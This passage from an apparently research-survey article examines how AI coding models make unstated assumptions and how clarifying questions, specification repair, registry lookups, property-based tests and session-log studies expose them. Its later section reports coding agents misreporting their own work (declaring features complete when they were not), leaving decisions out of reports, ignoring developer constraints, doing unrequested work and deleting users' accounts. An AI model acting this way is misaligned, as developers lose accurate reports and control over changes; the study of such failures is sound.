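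The better questions hardly improved the code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs were correct under CONTRA, 64.0% under ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when the model decided for itself. The first two differ by only two or three programs. A model can receive the right answer and still fail to implement it, as *SWE-Clar* also found.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin that reviews finished changes in Claude Code. One process reads the agent's report, while another examines the request and the code without seeing that report. Across 40 small changes to real Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44%) were missing from the agent's reports. The paper doesn't measure how many of the 116 a developer would have wanted to know about.

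In a demonstration, someone asked Claude Code to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a library that fetches web pages. The agent could have added only Brotli, but it wrote code that advertised every format an underlying library could detect, including one called zstd. The plugin flagged this choice and wrote a test that passes on the agent's version and fails on one that adds only Brotli. The review and test took 105 seconds and cost $0.23, while the coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. A developer can keep the test as a record of the choice.

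### Rewriting the request until the programs agree

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) proposes SpecFix, a procedure that responds to disagreement between programs without asking anyone. SpecFix groups 20 programs by behaviour and selects the largest group that passes any examples included in the request. If no group passes, it repairs one of the programs until that program passes. A model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes the smallest change to the request's wording that allows the selected program and rules out the others.

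One request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of the programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote performed both operations in sequence, as intended. The other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. After SpecFix inserted "Additionally" between the two instructions, every program was correct.

Across two benchmarks and three models, SpecFix changed 24% of the requests and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points. The gain came mostly from the requests it changed. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, it changed 65 requests, and correctness on those rose from 58.2% to 72.3%.

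Agreement alone contributed little to this improvement. In the same setting, making the programs agree raised overall correctness by 0.9%, making them match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. The examples helped more because they contain information about what the author wanted, while agreement only shows that the model now interprets the text consistently.

When a request has no examples, SpecFix favours the most common reading. It would rewrite "remove the record" to require permanent deletion, because that was the meaning in six of the ten readings. All later programs might then behave the same way, and the entropy would be zero, although nobody had asked the client. The assumption would have moved from the code into the requirements, where it would look like the client's decision, though the client would be more likely to notice it there.

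### Requirements analysis in Kiro

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, turns a user's prompt into a requirements document before it designs the software or writes code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* (May 2026) describes an optional step that checks this document for ambiguities, contradictions and gaps.

In the first stage, refinement, a language model rewrites vague requirements as testable ones. In the company's example, a property owner wants to delete a property from a website. One of the five original requirements is to "remove" the record, while another is to keep it for audits. The model resolves the contradiction by keeping the record but hiding it. It also adds three requirements, including one to reject the deletion if the property has active leases.

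The lease rule is sensible, but the original document never mentioned leases, and the owner might have preferred a warning. A stage meant to remove assumptions can add new ones. The owner may not notice them, since Kiro describes this work as happening automatically behind the scenes.

In the second stage, a language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, puts equivalent translations in the same group. This comparison covers every situation that the logic can describe, whereas running programs covers only the inputs tried. Kiro then calculates the semantic entropy and compares it with two thresholds:

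- Below the lower threshold, it accepts the most common translation without asking.
- Between the two, it finds a situation in which the two leading translations differ and asks the user about it.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the translations as unreliable, and the requirement needs rewording.

For "remove the record", the question would be whether to delete the record entirely or keep it stored but hidden. The user can keep the requirement as it is, choose a specific change, or let a language model decide. The model's answer is again a guess about the user's intent.

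The lower threshold determines which minority readings Kiro tells the user about. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33, so with a threshold of 0.4, Kiro would accept the majority reading without mentioning the other. The thresholds are adjustable, but the company doesn't publish their values.

The third stage looks for conflicts and missing cases. In an example about online orders, one rule requires a backorder when the item is out of stock, and another forbids all backorders. The solver finds that no system could obey both. It also finds a less obvious conflict. If a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order and the item is in stock, one rule requires the shop to fulfil the order and another forbids it. To find gaps, the solver searches for a situation in which no rule prescribes what to do.

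These checks can find problems even when all the translations of each sentence agree. They can also flag impossible situations, such as cancelling an order that nobody has submitted, because the document doesn't rule them out. Kiro tries to prevent this by asking a language model for background facts several times and keeping those that come up often, which also lets common assumptions into the logic.

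All of this is the company's own account of its product. It publishes no figures for how many ambiguities the analysis finds or how many of its questions are useful. It says only in general terms that models translate individual requirements well but are weaker at supplying unwritten knowledge about a field. The nearest measurement comes from a different system, VeriMed. According to Mitsui, VeriMed translated 64 medical device requirements five times each and got translations with different meanings for 12 of them. This suggests that repeated translation produces disagreements, but it doesn't show that those 12 requirements were ambiguous or that the other 52 were clear.

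### When every answer shares the assumption

If all ten readings of "remove the record" delete it permanently, the entropy is zero and the user gets no question. In the DevIntent experiment, a model's five attempts at an exercise usually all met the hidden requirements or all broke them, and Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic. This suggests that shared assumptions are common, but programs that fail the same test may still differ. In the exercise on unique values, one program might keep the order of first appearance, while another that uses a Python set could return the values in a different order. Both would fail the test for ascending order, but comparing them would reveal that the order was unspecified. Comparing the outputs of the experiment's programs would show how often this happens.

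In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis compared programs directly. They had three models write ten programs for each of 378 MBPP exercises, using ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of the descriptions. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically in 50–73% of the exercises. In 23–55% of the exercises, all ten behaved identically and were wrong.

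One of the original exercises, which asks for the largest value in a list that mixes text and numbers, shows how this happens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. Because its answers agreed, comparing them did not reveal the other reading.

The upper figures are probably too high because the tests still came from the original exercises, so a program could fail them by following the new wording. The experiments by Larbi and colleagues had the same limitation. With the original descriptions, all ten programs gave the same wrong answer in 10–16% of the MBPP exercises, though some of these may be ordinary mistakes rather than assumptions.

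Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogues using GPT-4.1-mini and the ambiguous MBPP exercises. Asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% achieved with the original descriptions. In 23.0% of the exercises, the model's programs all agreed on a wrong answer before it had asked anything. That share rose to 37.3% after one round of questions and 48.7% by the end. Two wrong programs may share a basic mistake and differ only on a minor edge case, so the model asks about the edge case and the mistake remains.

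More samples help, but slowly. If a model gives *k* identical answers, one can be 95% confident that it chooses some other reading less than a fraction *ε* of the time, where

*k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*)

Ten identical programs only bring *ε* down to about 26%, and reaching 1% takes about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating 300 programs for each of the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $13 for ten each. Even then, a developer would know only that the model rarely chooses another reading, and the client might still want that other reading.

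Comparing independent translations of a request into logic can also miss a misreading that the translators share. *FCP* (2026), which describes a system for verifying generated code, reports three tasks in which this happened. One task set rules for loading money onto a gift card. Read literally, the rules require the program to accept a load of $495.01, even though the bonus for that load then breaks a cap. Both translators and all three coding models counted the bonus towards the cap when deciding whether to accept the load. Under that reading, the load is rejected and the rules no longer contradict each other. The verification system had flagged the ambiguous phrase in the cap rule but not its effect on the loading rule, and it certified three programs that broke the loading rule.

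### Whether different models help

Models from different companies might make different assumptions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requests increase disagreement both within one model and between models, and it suggests comparing their outputs. Mitsui cites figures from this study showing that, with ambiguous requests, two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%. Some of the increase may come from different bugs, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a second model reveals twice as many open choices.

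*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used models to translate software, where a second model revealed an error by chance. The team tried the second model to save money, and its output differed from the first model's on one unit. The first model's translation of that unit turned out to be wrong, although it had passed the checks. The paper treats disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely and agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults.

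Studies of factual questions support this caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a second opinion may become less informative as models improve. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all failed six of 46 difficult science questions. But identical errors are more likely on questions with a few fixed options, whereas a program can go wrong in many more ways.

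Separate teams of people who write the same program can also make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by comparing the results of such programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the teams had interpreted ambiguous specifications in the same way.

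### Writing the alternative on purpose

CONTRA partly avoids the blind spot because it doesn't need the model to produce differing answers on its own. After generating a question, it writes programs for both answers, including one that the model would never have chosen unprompted. Mitsui uses a similar method. The model identifies an open choice, writes two throwaway programs that resolve it differently, and looks for an input that gives different outputs. The developer sees the two outputs and picks one, and Mitsui keeps the result.

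If two programs compute the volume of a sphere, a radius of 3.5 gives the same result under any sensible reading of the request, so it can't distinguish between readings. A radius of −2 produces an error in one program and a volume of −33.51 in the other. Mitsui calls the saved choice, input and output a "decision pin", which serves as both an instruction for later code and a test of it.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the two intended readings in 37 of the 40 small tasks. Mitsui then excluded pins that were unusable or separated the programs for an unrelated reason, which left 34 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. In 210 later attempts at writing code with a pin in the request, the models always followed the recorded choice on the saved input.

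The method still depends on the model thinking of the choice. Claude Sonnet 5 had also drafted the tasks, so the benchmark may contain few choices that a model would overlook. A model can also raise too many points. When Mitsui had a model review ten of the requests for unclear points, the model named the intended choice in all 30 reviews, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of the points concerned that choice.

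## Tests of checks against code, documents and mock-ups

A developer can compare a program that a model has written with something outside the model, such as a package registry, the rest of the project, a requirements document or a mock-up. This can reveal an assumption that all of the model's answers share, which comparing the answers with one another can't. These checks are most reliable for assumptions about fact, and they work for assumptions about intent only where somebody has written down or drawn what they want.

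### Packages and functions that do not exist

Most Python and JavaScript programs use packages from a public registry, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that neither registry contains. Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. This is also a security risk, because an attacker can register one of these names and wait for developers to install the package.

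*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models with the same prompts in April 2026. They invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named. Commercial models had therefore hardly improved, although the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so asking a second model whether a package exists is not a safe check. The models answered from memory, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error at once.

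A registry lookup does the same job without installing anything. A program collects the names from the code's install commands and import statements and looks up each one in the registry. This works without information about what the developer wants, but it can raise false alarms, because some Python packages have one name for installing and another for importing. The package installed as `opencv-python`, for example, is imported as `cv2`. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such imports as inventions. Correcting this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate of inventions by about a fifth.

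A lookup shows whether a package exists, but not whether it is the right one. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second filter that flags packages with suspicious details, such as few maintainers. In code from two fairly small models, 90 of the 179 flags were for names that already existed on PyPI, which the paper describes as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of those 90 flags were for six names, including `pil` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of well-known packages, so many of the flagged programs may have been fine.

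Invented functions and parameters need a different check. A compiler or type checker compares each call in the code with the library's declarations, which list its functions and the kinds of value they accept. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on Python code from six models, most of them older. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 8.1–40% of responses used library features that did not exist, and the tools detected 14–85% of these errors. After inspecting 600 cases by hand, the researchers estimated that even ideal tools of this kind could catch only 48.5–77% of such errors.

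One reason is that declarations leave out details. The numerical library NumPy has a function that picks random items from a one-dimensional list. A model passed it a list of pairs instead. The type checkers accepted this because the function's declaration does not specify the number of dimensions.

In two of the three sets of tasks, unclear prompts caused about a third of the apparent hallucinations about libraries. For example, when a prompt mentioned a "dataset", a model wrote code for a table with named columns, but the tests supplied a plain array. The resulting type error looks like a mistake about the library, but it came from the model's assumption about what the user meant.

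A function can also exist but behave differently from what the model expects. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) presents a set of tasks built around library functions that were renamed, were removed or changed behaviour between versions. Checking the code against the installed version would catch the renamed and removed functions. If only the behaviour has changed, the call is valid in both versions, so somebody has to run the code to see the difference.

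### What documentation changes

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much documentation helps models use changed library functions. The researchers collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all too recent for the models to have learned in training, and asked 11 older or smaller models to write an example using each changed function. Every prompt briefly described the change, and some also included the function's full documentation.

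Among the programs that at least tried to adopt the change, the full documentation raised the share that ran successfully from 42.55% to 66.36%, so about a third still failed. Common errors included wrong parameters and reliance on behaviour that the function did not have. Prompting the models to reason first, or to check their code against the documentation afterwards, raised the share that ran by about 11%.

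Documentation seems to help most when the model has no other way to find the facts. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to fix a module without seeing its source code. A written description of the module raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When agents could read the source, the description was redundant and sometimes did harm by encouraging them to rewrite a file that needed only a small repair, which suggests that opening the file is usually enough for a project's own code.

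Agents seldom consult library references unprompted. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that library references made up 1.3% of agents' documentation use in 557 real sessions. Agents turned to documentation first after only 5.4% of failures. A developer who wants an agent to look something up should probably make the lookup an explicit step.

### Assumptions about the rest of the project

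New code can be correct on its own and still rely on something the project lacks. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, call this the patchwork problem. Their tool builds eight graphs of a project, which record such things as its file imports, function calls, declared settings and the web addresses it serves. It then looks for inconsistencies between the graphs.

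The simplest example concerns environment variables, which are settings that a program receives from the system it runs on. For Python code, the tool works in four steps:

1. Find every place where the generated code reads a variable in a way that fails if the variable is missing.
2. Discard the places where the code handles a missing value.
3. Collect the names of all the variables that the project's configuration files declare.
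4. Report any variable that the code needs and the files do not declare.

The researchers tested the tool on 336 changes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, wrote for ten open-source projects. The tool found 67 structural failures in 42 of the changes, including functions that sometimes failed to return the promised value, mismatches between files, and undeclared settings. Among the usual checks, type checkers caught two of the 67 failures, and the projects' tests and security scanners caught none.

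The 67 faults are those that the graph tool found, so they exclude any that only a test would catch, and the result does not show that the usual checks miss 97% of all faults. Mothukuri and Parizi verified only 20 of the findings one by one. For the other 47, they relied on having refined the detectors until the known kinds of false alarm disappeared.

Failures were more frequent when the models saw project files as well as the task description. There were about 8 failures per 100 changes with the description alone, 33 when the model also saw ten similar files, and 25 when it had the files that the real change had needed. The comparison is rough because the groups contained somewhat different tasks, but one explanation may be that a model that sees more code also refers to more of it. Undeclared settings disappeared when the model had the files it needed, as one would expect if it had been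 guessing their names.

One detector infers a project's conventions from its code. If at least 90% of related web addresses require a login, it flags any of the others that let someone change or delete data. This could reveal a security assumption that no written rule addressed. The detector found nothing in the experiment. The threshold may be part of the reason, because a single address without a login can be flagged only in a group of at least ten. Another reason, according to Mothukuri and Parizi, is that many projects require a login for the whole application at once.

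They also ran the tool on 43 published projects written largely or entirely by AI and reported 1,152 findings in 35 of them. In one web application, the code read four variables that no configuration file declared, including a secret key for its database. The paper treats these as failures, but developers often keep secret keys out of published files and enter them directly on the server. The tool also assumes that Python packages are installed and imported under the same name, so some of its 474 findings about packages may be false alarms of the kind Churilov removed. Such findings are better treated as questions for the developer than as proven faults.

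### Turning assumptions into checks

A developer can also make a program test its own assumptions each time it runs. Sihler, Gerstl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis*, propose a tool that would find these assumptions by analysing the code and then insert the checks. Their example is an eight-line script in R, a language for statistics, that reads a file, averages a score for each age, compares two groups and draws a chart. They count ten assumptions in it, including:

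- the computer has R version 4.1 or newer;
- the file `data.csv` exists;
- the data has columns called `age` and `score`;
- the scores are numbers;
- the comparison involves exactly two groups;
- the measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution.

The tool would work out most of these constraints from the functions the script calls. For example, the script averages `score`, so that column must exist and contain numbers. The tool could add a line that stops the script with a clear message if it doesn't. Because the constraints come from the code, the tool should not repeat the error of one model in Wu's tests, which reported a token expiry that the code lacks.

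The last assumption in the list is the most dangerous, because violating it produces a wrong result with no error message. It is also the hardest to check. Sihler and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't determine from the data whether two measurements are independent. It also couldn't determine whether the client wanted the average score.

The proposal concerns scripts written by researchers, and only parts of the tool exist so far. One part looks for undeclared dependencies between scripts, such as when one uses a variable that another creates. It found them in 14.6% of 8,160 R projects. The same analysis should work on scripts written by an AI model, since it needs only the code.

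Giving a model data constraints as text is less reliable than having software enforce them. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) compared database commands that a model wrote with and without a list of constraints. With the list, the model added more checks, but it enforced the constraints in varied and complicated ways. For one constraint, the average command grew from 16 words to 153. In several cases the model mentioned a danger in its output but did not fix it in the code. The paper recommends putting the constraints in the database, which can reject any command that breaks them, whoever wrote it.

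### Tracing requirements to code and back

Requirement tracing compares a program with its requirements in both directions. In forward tracing, a reviewer looks for the code that implements each requirement and the test that checks it. A requirement with no code is an omission. In backward tracing, the reviewer looks for the requirement that each piece of code serves. Code that serves no requirement may reflect an unstated assumption, which the client can accept or change.

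The table traces a version of the login feature. Suppose the request also asked the system to record failed logins, and the model forgot.

| Requirement | Code | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the user's credentials | Compares an MD5 hash of the password with the stored hash | A wrong password gets no token | Implemented |
| Return a session token | Creates a random identifier | A correct password gets a token | Implemented |
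| Record failed logins | None | None | Omission |
| None | Raises an exception after three failed attempts | None | Candidate assumption |
| None | Keeps sessions in memory | None | Candidate assumption |

The table also shows two ways tracing can fail. First, the MD5 line passes because it serves a real requirement, even though that requirement never mentions MD5. To catch this, the reviewer has to ask whether the requirement determines the choice made in the line or only explains why the line exists. Second, tracing misses that tokens never expire, because no line of code sets an expiry date and there is nothing to trace. Kiro's logic checks, which look for situations that no rule covers, are better suited to finding such gaps in the requirements.

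Checking code against requirements by reading it is also hard. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, general review by models was barely better than chance, even though the faulty changes broke detailed written requirements. Writing a runnable test for each requirement seems to work better. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured this in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, using small Python tasks with deliberately brief requests.

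One request was for a function that expands a range such as "2-5" into a list of numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that rejected a reversed range with a clear message but crashed with an obscure error message on an entry such as "1-2-3". Another model then wrote tests for each program in one of two ways. In the first, it had only the request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the second, it also had a list of detailed rules and wrote one test for each. Both methods produced the same number of tests, and code that failed any test went back for repair.

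On a separate set of hidden tests, the final program was correct 38 percentage points more often with the rules than without them. The format of the rules mattered little. The model's own tests caught all 30 bugs when based on the list and 27 when based on a plain paragraph, but only two when the model had to plan them without the rules.

The rules contained information that the request left out, so the experiment mostly shows the value of written requirements, which somebody still has to think of. In six further tasks, the rules came from published standards, such as the one for ISBN book numbers. Tests based on those rules caught every bug, while tests based on the request alone caught 32%. A team whose product has to follow a standard can therefore get many of its rules from that standard without asking the client.

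### Reviewers and testers also guess

Without the rules, the model's tests also rejected 33% of the correct programs, compared with none when it had them. It had to guess the expected output, and some of its guesses were wrong. The figure rose to 68% in a comparison where Python's standard library defined the correct behaviour, even though running the library would have given the right answers. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports a similar problem in a sample of 100 invalid tests written by models, 28 of which checked for behaviour that the specification did not require.

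A model that reviews code can also make assumptions about parts of the project it hasn't seen. Suppose it sees only the changed lines of a function that doesn't check its input. It may object even though the calling code already checks the input, or it may approve the change because it assumes the calling code does. The instruction to open a file before making claims about it is therefore as useful for a reviewer as for the model that writes the code.

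### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one input against one expected output. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input and tries it on many generated ones. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) defines the rule in this form:

for every input *x*, if pre(*x*) holds, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds

Here *f* is the program, pre(*x*) is the condition a valid input must meet, and *P* is the property that relates the input to the output. For a function that sorts numbers, one property is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. Another is that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The Python tool Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default.

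Generating more inputs doesn't help if the property being tested doesn't cover the choice that the description left open. In the DevIntent exercise on unique values, a tester working from the shortened description might require that the output contain every value from the input exactly once. Programs that sort the values and programs that keep their original order would both pass. Catching the difference requires a property about order, which is the requirement missing from the description. A model can also invent such a property. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a property-based tester caught 28 of the 30 bugs but also enforced requirements that the specification did not contain.

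The source of the properties affects which faults they find. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. In one method, Claude Opus 5 wrote down properties from the requirements before it opened the code. In the other, the same model saw only the code. Together they found 169 candidate bugs:

| Found by | Candidate bugs |
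|---|---|
| Both methods | 70 |
| Properties that started from the requirements | 56 |
| Properties that came from the code alone | 43 |

Among the bugs that only one method found, those found from the requirements more often involved wrong calculations or process steps, while those found from the code more often involved badly formed input. A rule that the code applies consistently but wrongly will pass any test derived from that code. The total of 169 bugs is uncertain because another copy of Claude Opus 5 judged which failures were real bugs, although people checked a sample of 25.

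The requirements method also produced a list of its properties in ordinary language. A client could read the list without knowing how to program and might notice a wrong property. But the properties came from a model's interpretation of the document, so they can contain assumptions too.

### When the tests repeat the mistake

If a model writes a program and then tests it in the same session, its tests may treat the program's behaviour as correct. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty solutions to short Python exercises and had five models write tests for them. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct one passed.

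Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. Giving the model the description along with the code hardly helped, which suggests that a model relies mainly on the code once it has seen it. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

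The number of tests doesn't explain the difference, since some of the less effective methods produced more of them. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain it either, because it was above 90% for almost every method. A team that judges its tests by coverage could therefore trust tests that confirm the model's mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the fault (3.84% of all tests) than tests that exposed it (2.98%).

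Konstantinou and colleagues kept only faults that most of the existing tests had missed, so both detection rates are lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes. Even so, a fresh session missed three-quarters of these faults. Hiding the code prevents the model from copying the code's behaviour, but the model may still give the tests the same defaults as the program. Using a fresh session helps and takes little effort, but an expected result from the client is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

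### Comparing a page with its mock-up

When the design is a mock-up image, a reviewer can compare it with a screenshot of the finished page to find elements the model invented or left out. If an element appears in both but its size or spacing differs, the model probably guessed the value.

In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested whether models guess values. They took 30 real web pages with repeated elements, such as a column of equally wide cards, and made one element 10% or 20% larger or smaller than the rest. They gave the model a screenshot and the page's code with that element's size blanked out, and asked it to fill in the size.

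When an element had been altered to differ in size from its neighbours, five models from early 2026 usually gave the neighbours' size instead. They did this for 69.78% of the altered card widths and 80.22% of the altered font sizes, and gave the correct size for only 21.17% and 7.89%, respectively. Codex-5.3 did best, with 68.61% of the widths correct but only 13.89% of the font sizes. The models missed smaller differences more often: 82.2% of the time when a card was 10% wider than the others, compared with 50.7% when it was 20% narrower.

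Poor visual perception only partly explains these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated that one card was about 118% as wide as the others, which should have led it to the correct answer of 120%, but it answered 100% to match the pattern. That answer contradicts the design, as did the models' output when they turned a reversed sales process back into the usual one.

The wording of the task may have made the bias worse. The prompt asked the model to recreate a described pattern, such as four stacked cards, which could suggest that the cards should match. The surrounding code also gave the usual size for every other card. A model that builds a page from a picture alone has no such code to copy, though it may have the same bias. Measuring the finished page would catch these errors, because a program can easily detect a card that is 500 pixels wide when it should be 600.

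Broader benchmarks give less detail about individual errors. In *WebMMU* (2025), models turned sketches of web pages into code, and another model scored the results out of five. The best models scored above 4 on simple designs but at most 3.4 on complex ones, and they had the most trouble with spacing. A sketch often doesn't specify exact spacing, so some of the spacing errors may be reasonable guesses that differ from the original page.

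A mock-up also shows a page in only one state. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing mostly static pages, and adds 871 actions, such as clicking and typing, on 103 pages from real websites. Its tests compare the generated page's behaviour with the original's. A developer working from a new mock-up can't make this comparison because there is no original page.

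Suppose a mock-up shows a customer's five most recent orders on a wide screen. The table lists some situations that the picture leaves open.

| Situation | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| The customer has no orders | Whether to show a blank space, a message or a link to the shop |
| The orders fail to load | Whether to show an error, try again or display old data |
| The customer has 500 orders | Whether to show them all, split them into pages or stop at five |
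| The customer uses a phone | Which columns to shrink, move or hide |

A page can match the mock-up exactly and still handle all four situations badly. If the orders fail to load and the page displays "You have no orders", a customer may think a purchase has disappeared. Comparing screenshots won't reveal this, because the mock-up doesn't show what happens when loading fails. The developer has to open the page in each situation and ask the client whether the result is acceptable, or ask for the missing pictures before the model starts.

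## Records of real coding sessions, interviews and incident reports

Records of ordinary work show which requirements people leave out and which of a model's wrong guesses bother them enough to complain. These records include logs of coding sessions, companies' usage data, interviews and incident reports. They lack the control of an experiment, in which the researcher chooses which requirement to leave out and knows the right answer.

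### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Developers used the agent inside a code editor in 12,231 sessions and from a terminal in the other 8,343. Most of the logs came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents. The rest came from an early version of SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to publish.

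The researchers looked for breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They did this in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a record of every breakdown it found, with quotations from the conversation.
2. The same model went through the records again and discarded those that the quotations did not support. This left 16,118 of the original 29,896.
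3. GPT-5.4 labelled each remaining record with what went wrong, why, what damage it did and how it ended.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and found that the procedure had missed few visible breakdowns. The labels are less certain. In a sample of 100 records, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for what went wrong, but only 72% of the time for the cause. The experts themselves had initially agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases, so figures about causes are approximate.

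| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had set | 38.33% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete when a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Wrote a test that expected 1961 where the function returned 1936 |
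| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the source files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Joined two commands with a symbol the terminal did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

Misreadings of what the developer wanted are the closest match to wrong assumptions about intent. GPT-5.4 traced 44.10% of these misreadings to an underspecified instruction. Those cases make up about 12% of all episodes. In one example, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and made the page load more memes as the user scrolled. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually.

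The agent partly stated its choice when it mentioned making the page scrollable. But it also called the result pagination, and the developer seems to have kept expecting numbered pages or a "next" button. Asking whether the developer wanted scrolling or separate pages would have settled this before the agent wrote any code.

When agents misdiagnose a project, they have often made assumptions about facts. In one session, a build failed because of warnings in named source files. The agent told the developer that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer built the project again and got the same errors from the same files. Acting before gathering enough information about the project was the most common cause of misdiagnoses, at 41.01%.

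GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the episodes with broken constraints to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, so unstated assumptions can't explain most of them. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped in these cases because the agent already had the answer.

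The boundary between the categories is blurred, though. In one episode labelled as a broken constraint, an agent repeatedly changed a login service's settings in ways that deleted users' accounts or would have deleted them. According to the record, the agent should have inferred the rule against this once the first loss became visible. So the 38.33% includes at least some requirements that the developer had not stated at the start.

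Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved broken constraints or inaccurate reports grew. The share that involved misread intent showed no significant trend within either editor or terminal sessions. These trends reflect both better models and changes in who used the tools and for what, so they don't show that models failed to improve at inferring intent.

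### Assumptions that leave no complaint

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of those, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The study counted a breakdown only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected, so it would usually miss a wrong guess that the agent noticed and repaired before the developer commented. The 3% figure is therefore not a measure of how many of their own mistakes agents catch. It does show that, once a developer had a reason to complain, the visible repairs rarely happened without the developer's involvement.

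The same rule excludes every assumption that a developer accepted without comment. Suppose an agent builds a login system that keeps user sessions in memory. The log will contain no complaint if the developer moves the sessions to a database by hand or never reads the code. If the sessions stay in memory and a restart logs everyone out a month later, the complaint may appear in a new conversation as an ordinary bug report, with no link to the original request.

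Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit problems developers worked around without comment. They add that some kinds of problem are missed more than others, because developers are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a minor coding error they can fix quickly.

The discarded records give some idea of what the study leaves out. In about a third of them, roughly 4,800 records, GPT-5.4 had flagged the agent for misreading the developer's intent or doing something unrequested, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Many of these developers may have been happy with the result, and others may not have noticed the agent's choice, but the logs don't show which.

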